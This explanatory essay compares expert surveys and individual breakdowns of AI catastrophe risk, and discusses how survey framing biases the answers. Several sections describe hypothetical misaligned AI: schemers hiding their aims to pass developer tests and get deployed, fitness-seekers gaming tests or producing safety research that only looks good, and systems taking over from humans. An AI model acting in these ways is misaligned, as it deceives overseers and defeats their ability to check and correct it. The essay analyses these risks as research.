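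Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, gives the same reason for having expected larger shares for war and misuse: people could do terrible things with AI before anyone builds a system capable of taking over. The respondents evidently didn't think this raised the shares for war and misuse by much.

The post also gives results from a longer, unpublished paper, in which the median respondent put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 10%. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so two people who gave misuse the same share, conditional on a catastrophe, could differ by a factor of 1,000 on its absolute probability.

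Clarke and colleagues say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and advise readers to treat it as one piece of evidence among many. The survey is also old, as respondents answered it more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. At the time, almost all the scenarios except "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

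Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their Delphi study covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and misaligned AI. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

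The study had three rounds. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them in writing. In October, they saw how the group had answered, read the explanations without names attached, and could then change their ratings. They repeated this in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to well-known colleagues. Reading other people's reasons also helps remove disagreements that arise only because experts understood a definition differently.

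For each risk, the experts distributed 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for "business as usual", meaning that governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. An expert who put 20 points on the top level was giving a 20% probability of catastrophe from that risk by 2030. (They also rated a scenario with cost-effective safeguards, which lowered every average.)

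Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused financial losses of at least $100 billion, or reached the top level in any of eight other areas. Examples include a total surveillance state and the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with colleagues in Queensland, told the experts to go by the highest level when a risk could cause several types of harm, so a loss of $100 billion would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

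These are the average probabilities for the risks closest to the failure mechanisms:

| Risk | What it covers | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves | 21.5% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to develop or use weapons, including malicious software | 21.0% | 84 |
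| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and resources in the hands of a few | 18.0% | 80 |
| Misalignment | AI systems acting against human goals or values | About 17% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | A race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 68 |

Saeri and colleagues state that cost-effective safeguards would reduce the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9%, which implies 17% without those safeguards. Misalignment here covers specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and scheming together.

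The order of the five risks is uncertain. Even the highest and lowest figures in the table, for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%), have overlapping intervals. These intervals account for how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not for how far all such experts might be from the truth.

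The order also depends on whether one looks at catastrophes or at harm in general. When Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity, false information came fifth and misalignment missed the top five. But false information had a 12.8% probability of catastrophe, lower than the figure for misalignment. This can happen when experts are confident that one risk will do considerable harm but think another is more likely to do either very little or a great deal.

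The probabilities are not shares of a total, because several catastrophes could happen by 2030 and a single one could count under several risks. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, fits both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The five probabilities in the table sum to about 94%. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%, and those 18 alone sum to more than 220%.

No one can turn these probabilities into conditional shares without also knowing the probability of at least one catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about. Someone who agreed with every average in the table would have to put that probability at 21.5% or higher, because that is the average for dangerous capabilities alone. Both 40% and 80% are therefore compatible with the study. At 40%, misalignment would play a part in 17/40, or about 43%, of the cases in which there was a catastrophe.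 At 80%, it would play a part in only about 21%.

The experts' written comments also show that similar numbers can reflect different expectations. On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI systems would be able to complete engineering tasks that take people 40 to 80 hours, which would make sustained attacks on critical infrastructure possible. Another warned that even modest misalignment could cost billions if it affected many AI agents at once. A third denied that AI has goals of its own and attributed the harm to human values built into the system. Saeri and colleagues found that even after reading one another's arguments, experts still differed sharply over how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes, particularly for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and power centralization.

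The probabilities may be too high for several reasons. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and some had nominated themselves. Each also rated the dangers they worked on, which may well be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and also warn that the thresholds in different areas may not represent equal harm. A permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example, might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to one million. An 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralization and a 21% chance from weapons may therefore refer to very different amounts of harm.

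### Wave 9 of the forecasting panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about the future of AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel answered its ninth set of questions, Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the institute reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

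The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it would happen by 2035.

The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

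This order is weak evidence about the causes of larger disasters, because fifty deaths is a low threshold that a single plane crash or hospital power failure could reach. It also doesn't show how much of the risk the forecasters would attribute to misalignment, because "infrastructure errors" describes where the harm occurs. An infrastructure control system might fail because it has learned the wrong goal, because it is gaming its performance measure, or because it isn't very good.

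The institute also asked a question with a far higher threshold, the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million people today. Panel members answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks.

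| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |

When the question didn't specify a rate of progress, experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

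To find AI's share of all catastrophic risk, the institute also asked for the probability of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. It divided each person's figure for AI by their figure for all causes and took the median of the results, which avoids combining medians from different people. This median is AI's share of the risk from anything that could kill a tenth of humanity, whereas the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues took an AI catastrophe as given and asked what kind it was.

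AI's share of the total risk can more than double without the other risks falling. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause, which leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes. With slow progress, the AI risk was 2% and made up 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5 points. This calculation is rough because it treats the medians as if they came from one person, but it suggests that experts expect rapid progress, on balance, to add a new risk on top of the existing ones.

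The forecasters disagreed about what should count toward AI's share. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the main dangers from other sources were substantial even without AI. Two people could therefore have the same expectations about a future pandemic and still disagree about whether to attribute it to AI if AI had helped someone design the pathogen. The institute describes the catastrophe as "AI-related" in one place and "directly caused by AI" in another, which leaves some room for this disagreement.

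### Threshold, deadline and kind of probability

The three studies asked about different amounts of harm over different periods, and their answers are different kinds of quantity:

| Study | Harm that counts | Period | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey | An existential catastrophe | No deadline | Conditional share of each scenario |
| Delphi study | More than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion, or a comparable harm | To 2030 | Absolute probability for each risk |
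| Wave 9, major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | To 2050 | Absolute probability, with an order of likely sources |
| Wave 9, catastrophe | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Absolute probability, and AI's share of all catastrophic risk |

The Delphi experts put the probability that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%, while the Wave 9 panel gave all AI-related catastrophes together only 0.3%. Much of the gap must come from the threshold, since the panel's definition of catastrophe requires at least 800 times as many deaths. Saeri and colleagues give the same explanation for why forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

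The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The panel's forecast for a major harm event allows a rough check because it also uses a figure of $100 billion. The forecast is a 62% chance by 2050, with a quarter of that falling before 2031, which makes the chance before 2031 about 15%. That is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities, even though 50 deaths would be enough for the panel's event and the Delphi threshold is a million.

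Part of the remaining difference may come from losses that build up gradually. The panel had to forecast a single event, but the Delphi experts rated the harm from each risk over five years, and some may have added up many small losses. In another Wave 9 question, for example, the median expert predicted that even with slow AI progress, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would grow from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. At that rate, they would pass $100 billion in total by 2029 without any single disaster, although AI would be involved in only some of the crimes.

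The Delphi experts could also count harms to democracy or privacy, which the panel's question left out. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the institute reports medians. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes.

The 2020 survey's shares are conditional, so they can't show which of the other two studies has the more realistic probabilities. All three studies rank the sources of risk, but the rankings differ. The researchers surveyed in 2020 gave AI takeover almost twice the share they gave war and misuse combined. The Delphi experts put weapons and cyberattacks slightly ahead of misalignment, while the panel expected a major harm event to come mainly from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks.

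One person could hold all three views. She might think that existing systems can cause accidents and help with cyberattacks, but that only much more capable ones could take over the world. Misuse and accidents would then dominate her estimates over five years or at a threshold of 50 deaths, and takeover would dominate her estimates for permanent catastrophes with no deadline. It is also possible that the groups disagree, or that they would have agreed if they had seen the same options. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to ask the same people about the same list of mechanisms at more than one threshold and over more than one period.

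## How do individual researchers break down their own estimates?

Some researchers have published their own estimates along with the separate probabilities they combined to reach them. Readers can therefore see which assumptions matter and try different ones, whereas a survey average shows little about how respondents reached their answers.

There are two main ways to do the sums. One is to list steps that must all happen before there is a catastrophe, and multiply their probabilities. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps:

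P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The other is to list separate routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough, and add up their probabilities. If no catastrophe can count under two routes:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

Only the routes have shares that sum to 100%. A catastrophe that follows a chain involves every step in it, so each step would have a share of 100%.

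### Six steps to losing control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that misaligned AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would lead to.

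| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that wouldn't | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
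| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third step especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers might only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and strong training against visible power-seeking might help considerably with that. He also expected ordinary testing to catch many failures, unless the system actively deceived its developers.

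This step combines several failure mechanisms. Developers might find a dangerous system attractive because it hides its aims, because it is so profitable that they overestimate their control over it, or because they fear falling behind a less careful rival. The 40% covers scheming, overconfidence and competition together, and Carlsmith's figures don't show how much each contributes.

The 5% also covers only one threat model. Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people and those in which misaligned systems ruin the future without seeking power.

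In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't publish new figures for the individual steps, but modest increases would double the product. For example, raising the first five probabilities by no more than 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, gives 10.4%.

Carlsmith's original estimate was unstable too. Using low-end and high-end figures for the steps gave him results from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

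### Do long chains make catastrophe look too unlikely?

Yudkowsky calls one objection to this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy* describes it as listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. The alleged problem is that someone who tries hard enough can make almost anything look unlikely this way.

The standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the outset. His more likely mistake was to think that even after passing the first four stages, Trump would have at best a 50% chance of passing each of the last two. Success in four stages should have made Silver doubt his whole picture of the race. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes Yudkowsky, who adds that people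 find it hard to revise their beliefs far enough when they only imagine the earlier stages coming true.

The same could have happened with Carlsmith's fifth step. To judge it, he had to imagine a world in which power-seeking AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. He said things would look "dire" by then, but he still gave only a 40% chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. Someone who lived through those events might give a much higher figure.

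The objection is to the probabilities people multiply, not to multiplying them. For example, many people hesitate to call anything 97% likely, and this matters more in a longer chain. Six steps at 97% give a product of 83%, but six steps at 90% give only 53%.

Carlsmith accepted that these biases could affect his estimate. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, for instance, even without a strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and he would have added a percentage point or two to allow for such cases.

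But he pointed out that some outcomes do require many things to happen. A person who estimates the conclusion directly, or in only one or two steps, may overlook some of them. Possible bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better.

As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.55%, close to his original result. The agreement is weak evidence against bias, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in the six steps. He doubted that the check did much. A better test would use people who had never seen the six-step version.

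Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues instead that most of the ways the future could go end in ruin, and that survival requires several things to go right. On his view, people must solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that deploy the systems must be able to do so safely, and there must be a workable plan for preventing global destruction. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%, not counting misuse.

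If survival requires four things, each with a 50% chance given that the earlier ones went right, the chance of survival is 0.5⁴ = 6.25% and the chance of ruin is 93.75%. Yudkowsky's objection applies to this reasoning too, but here the bias would make survival look too unlikely. For example, people who solve alignment may well be more competent than average at deploying AI safely.

### Barriers that must all fail

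The same 50% figures can also give a 6.25% chance of ruin. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive the development of AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI systems from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them powerful enough.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
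- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each acts as a barrier, and humanity is destroyed only if they all fail:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

The paper includes estimates for several imaginary people. An "alignment fan" gives the four barriers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. If each barrier has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25%.

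Soares's argument gives such a different result because he thinks survival requires several things at once, whereas Cappelen and colleagues think one working barrier is enough. The difference is partly in how much each condition includes. In their model, alignment is a sufficient barrier only if it keeps every extremely powerful system from destroying humanity over a few thousand years, which one company couldn't achieve just by aligning its own systems. Someone who understands the barrier this way should give it a lower probability.

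Small disagreements about the barriers can lead to large disagreements about the chance of destruction. Someone who gives each barrier a 90% chance of success gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic figures unreasonable, given the problems they find with each barrier. They argue that even someone who is 80% confident in the plateaus needs to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%.

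As with Carlsmith's steps, the risk can't be divided among the barriers, because destruction requires all four to fail. But the model shows how much improving one barrier would reduce the risk if the others stayed the same. If the alignment fan's confidence in oversight rose from 40% to 70%, her estimate of the risk would fall by half, to 10.8%.

The other estimates might not stay the same. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a more powerful system bypasses the technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight makes a ban less likely in this scenario, so a person who raises her estimate for oversight may have to lower her estimate for a cultural plateau.

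### Adding up separate routes

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published probabilities for several kinds of bad outcome. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out his probabilities as a diagram.

| Outcome | Probability | Share of the 46% |
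|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | 33% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter ones and there is a takeover later | 7% | 15% |
| Most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | 33% |

The shares sum to 101% because of rounding. AI takeover has a total probability of 22% and a 48% share, close to the average share in the 2020 survey. The last row includes people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, or making unwise commitments during a period of very rapid technological change.

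Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within those ten years. Takeovers account for 11 of those 20 percentage points, so he added only the other 9 to the 22% for takeover to avoid counting the same futures twice.

He distinguished death from takeover because people often confused the two when they asked him about "doom". He thought AI systems might well take over without killing most people. He also distinguished takeover by human-built systems from takeover by their successors, since only the first had much to do with his research. He advised readers not to defer to his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built systems, and to give even less weight to his other figures, which he said could change from day to day.

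Separating the routes also helps in choosing remedies, because a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of access to advanced AI. Some dangers are a reason to restrict access to governments and trusted organisations, but the danger of concentrated power is a reason to widen it. In Christiano's breakdown, restricting access might reduce the 9% for war and terrorism while increasing the chance of a permanent dystopia.

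A more recent estimate comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander starts from the "point of no return". This is when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to cross it will want to do so. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else will permanently curtail human potential. Treating the 20% as the chance that they succeed, the total is:

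0.20 + (1 − 0.20) × 0.30 = 0.44

This is almost the same as Christiano's 46%, but the two researchers divide the risk differently. Christiano's 22% includes takeovers that leave most people alive. Alexander's 20% covers only systems that aim to eliminate humanity, and his 30% combines partly misaligned AI with bioweapons, nuclear war and regimes with abhorrent values. Misalignment could therefore account for anything from 45% of his total to nearly all of it. Alexander's total is also conditional on AI reaching the point of no return, while Christiano's is not.

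Alexander's estimate is 20% rather than higher because he hopes companies can solve alignment by running millions of AI systems that are no smarter than the best human researchers. The danger depends on whether these systems can do this before more capable ones cross the point of no return. He can also think of many ways for people to succeed, and all of them would have to fail, which is similar to the reasoning about barriers.

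Both estimates account for the work people are likely to do on safety. If companies did only the safety work that ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, Alexander would raise his estimate from 20% to 50%. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, Christiano would raise his estimate for human-built systems from 15% to about 50%. A mechanism's share can therefore be small because researchers expect others to deal with most of the danger, and it would grow if everyone treated the small share as a reason to stop working on safety.

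### Which motives would a misaligned system have?

Christiano's 15% doesn't show why the systems would take over. They might have been hiding their aims since training, or discovered only later that taking control was the best way to get a high score. A few researchers have tried to work out which motives training is likely to produce.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use baseline machine learning methods to train systems that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

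The 25% is conditional on developers training such systems in this way, so it is neither the probability of a catastrophe through scheming nor scheming's share of AI risk. For example, someone might agree with the 25%, give an 80% chance that developers will train such systems in this way, and think scheming systems have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her probability of a catastrophe through scheming would then be 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 2%. If her estimate for AI risk as a whole is 20%, scheming accounts for one tenth of it.

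Later evidence has made some people less worried. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses models such as DeepSeek's R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models know a lot about how AI training works, have enough room to think through a takeover plan, and sometimes game their tasks. The author would once have given such models a non-negligible chance of scheming, but the reasoning they wrote in ordinary training showed no sign of it. This evidence covers only those models and would miss any scheming they didn't write down.

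Researchers have since paid more attention to other motives. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the idea that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a system led to the behaviour it rewards. They identify three kinds of motive that could lead to equally good results in training:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to it, such as being the system that the developer deploys.
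- A schemer wants something further off, such as long-term power, and performs well because this helps it survive training and get deployed.
- A "kludge" has a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a grader in another.

Schemers, fitness-seekers, kludges and systems with the motives their developers intended can all behave the same way in training, so their probabilities depend on other considerations. Far more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are kinds of fitness-seeking, which favours scheming. But a schemer has to work out that performing well serves its long-term goal, and a fitness-seeker can skip this reasoning, so training that rewards quick thinking may favour fitness-seekers. It may also favour kludges, which can rely on simple habits. A schemer that pursues reward throughout training might lose its original goal and come to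 want reward for its own sake. The system may also end up with the intended motives, particularly if its developers have described them clearly in its training material.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't assign percentages to the motives. Any percentages would depend on whether one counts systems before or after developers test them and decide which to deploy. Suppose that out of 100 training runs, 50 produce the intended motives, 40 produce fitness-seekers and 10 produce schemers. The tests catch 32 of the fitness-seekers, which misbehave openly when there is reward to be had, but only 2 of the schemers, which behave well to get deployed. Eight of each remain, so schemers have gone from a fifth of the misaligned systems to half.

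The numbers are invented, but *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns of a similar effect. If developers keep training against visible signs of misalignment, they may end up with a schemer or with a fitness-seeker that cares mainly about being deployed, both of which have a reason to hide their misalignment. This kind of analysis also has limits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when AI systems reflect on their own motives, which could matter a great deal for very capable systems.

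Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that fitness-seeking is more likely than scheming but less dangerous. It also argues that fitness-seeking increasingly resembles the misalignment found in existing systems, which write code to match particular tests and play down problems with their work. The paper considers the danger lower because many fitness-seekers would be satisfied with rewards that people could easily provide, and one copy of a system may have no interest in helping another. Fitness-seekers are also likely to misbehave early enough for developers to notice.

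This comparison doesn't settle which motive carries more risk. If fitness-seeking were three times as likely as scheming but a third as likely to end in catastrophe, the two would contribute equally. The percentages that Redwood Research does give are for dividing research effort, not risk. It also says that four pathways probably account for most of the risk from misalignment other than scheming:

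- Fitness-seekers do safety research that looks good to the people who check it but is actually poor, which gives developers false confidence.
- During a long deployment, one copy of a system takes up an ambitious goal and spreads it to others, for example through shared memory.
- Hostile people or other AI systems offer fitness-seekers cheap rewards for helping them take power.
- Very capable fitness-seekers take control from humans to make sure of getting what they want.

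Even this claim depends on how one counts causes. On the second pathway, the systems that take over no longer care mainly about reward. Redwood Research still attributes the catastrophe to fitness-seeking, because preventing that original motive would have averted it. But the catastrophe also counts as value drift, and as scheming if the systems hide their new goal until they can act on it.

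## Does the list of options shape the answer?

A survey designer decides how many failure mechanisms to list, how finely to divide them, and how to describe each one. These choices can change people's answers even if their beliefs about AI stay the same. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, the weather and causes of death. Their findings make it possible to check how much the lists might have affected answers to the AI surveys.

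### Causes missing from the list

A fault tree is a diagram in which engineers sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start, with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 cases in which a car failed to start and to say how many belonged to each branch.

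Students who saw the whole tree put about 8% of the cases under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had put 39% of the cases under those three branches, so the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there and gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

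Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. When Fischhoff and colleagues removed three branches from the tree, the share for "all other problems" rose by only about half as much as it should have. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was split in two.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people assign too little probability to "all other problems". People may not think of causes that aren't listed (availability). They may count unlisted causes under the listed ones, as when someone counts a broken starter as battery trouble (ambiguity). Or they may trust that the list includes everything important (credibility). All three could affect a survey about AI. If the list omits engineering errors, a respondent who worries about them could forget them while answering, count them as "rogue AI", or assume that experts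 left them out because they hardly matter.

Respondents to the 2020 survey of AI risk scenarios may have given "other scenarios" too small a share, even though its median share, 20%, was the highest. In the fault-tree experiments, researchers could see this error only because another group had seen the full list. To run the same test on AI risk, a researcher would have to add some of the "other" scenarios that respondents described to the list for a random half of a new sample, then check whether the added scenarios took their shares from "other" or from the scenarios already named.

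### Describing a category in more detail

In 1994, Tversky and Koehler proposed *Support Theory* to explain why two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. They assume that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If s(A) is the support for description A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, then:

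P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's main claim is about what happens when someone unpacks A into its components, A₁ and A₂:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

When a description is split into components, the components together have at least as much support as the original, usually because naming them reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose "misalignment" has a support of 4 for a respondent and "all other causes" has 6, so she gives misalignment 4/(4 + 6) = 40%. A different list can change her answer even if her opinion of AI stays the same. If the survey instead lists "scheming" and "other misalignment", each with a support of 3, she gives the two together 6/(6 + 6) = 50%. If it keeps misalignment as one option and splits the other causes, raising their support from 6 to 8, she gives misalignment 4/(4 + 8) = 33%.

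Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which sum to 73%. The gap was larger for unnatural causes, with 32% for the whole category and a total of 53% for its parts.

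Asking for frequencies reduced the effect. When people estimated what percentage of all deaths had each cause, they gave natural causes 56% as a single category and 67% as the sum of its parts. For unnatural causes, the figures were 39% and 53%. Frequency questions may be hard to apply to existential catastrophes, which have no past cases to count. A survey could still ask respondents to imagine 100 futures in which AI causes a catastrophe and sort them by cause. However, the fault-tree experiments used a very similar format, and people still overlooked the missing branches.

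### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about a set of options has no reason to favour any of them, so she would give each a probability of 50% if there were two and 16.7% if there were six. Psychologists call this even split the ignorance prior.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, proposed that people who know something about a subject often start by splitting probability evenly among the options and then adjust too little. They found this bias towards equal probabilities in five studies, with both separate events and ranges of a number. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even decision analysts, whose job includes helping others to state probabilities, were susceptible.

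A designer can set the starting point without listing any options. Suppose the question is how likely Sunday is to be the hottest day of next week. A person who thinks of two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest or that it isn't, starts at one half, while a person who thinks of seven days starts at one seventh. Small differences in wording can suggest one view or the other. Fox and Rottenstreich reported effects of this kind in 2003. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports partition dependence overall but found that the effect varied more with context than expected.

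*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes the pull with a simple model. A person's answer is a weighted average of what she believes and the even split:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/n)

Here n is the number of options and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If she believes misuse has a 40% share and w is 0.3, she will answer 43% when there are two options, about 36% with four, and about 32% with eight.

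In this model, the pull shrinks the gap between two options on the same list, but it can't reverse their order because it adds the same amount to both. If a survey gives scheming 30% and war less, the ranking is therefore safer to rely on than the 30% figure. The order can still depend on the list if the survey's designer divides one category more finely than another.

Letting people give a range, such as 10% to 40%, doesn't remove partition dependence, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, even though a range lets them express their ignorance without dividing the probability evenly. Experience is a more promising remedy. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people also spread money and choices according to how the options were grouped, but did so less when they had relevant experience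 or strong preferences. Their studies were about allocations rather than probabilities, but the result agrees with what Fox and Clemen found about knowledge.

It isn't clear how much knowledge of this kind anyone has about AI catastrophes. AI safety researchers know the arguments for each scenario, but none of them has seen one happen, whereas a mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start.

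### Testing the 2020 survey for equal shares

The 2020 survey had six options, so a respondent who knew nothing about the subject would have given each one 16.7%. The mean for each of the five named scenarios was between 15% and 18%. An even split would have given the three AI takeover scenarios a total of 50%, and their actual mean total was 49%. From the averages alone, it is hard to distinguish the specialists' answers from an even split.

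Respondents can't all have split the probability evenly among the scenarios, because they disagreed strongly, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them.

The model limits how strong the pull could have been for the most confident respondents. Even someone certain of one scenario would give it only (1 − w) + w/6, so an answer of 70% requires w to be at most 0.36. Other respondents may have felt a stronger pull, since most of them had little confidence in their estimates.

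The averages were probably close to equal because Clarke and colleagues chose scenarios that were already prominent, so each had supporters, and the supporters of different scenarios roughly balanced one another.

A moderate pull could still matter. Suppose w was 0.3 for everyone and the survey had combined the three takeover scenarios into one option, leaving four options instead of six. An even split would then have given takeover 25% instead of 50%, and the mean answer would have fallen by 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 percentage points, from 49% to about 41%.

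The value of 0.3 is invented, but a survey could measure the real one by giving each list to a random half of the respondents. If the takeover shares differed by 7.5 points, w would be 0.3, and researchers could then infer what respondents believed. This test would be easy to add to any survey of mechanisms. It would also capture the effects of unpacking, since both theories predict that three takeover options will get a larger combined share than a single option.

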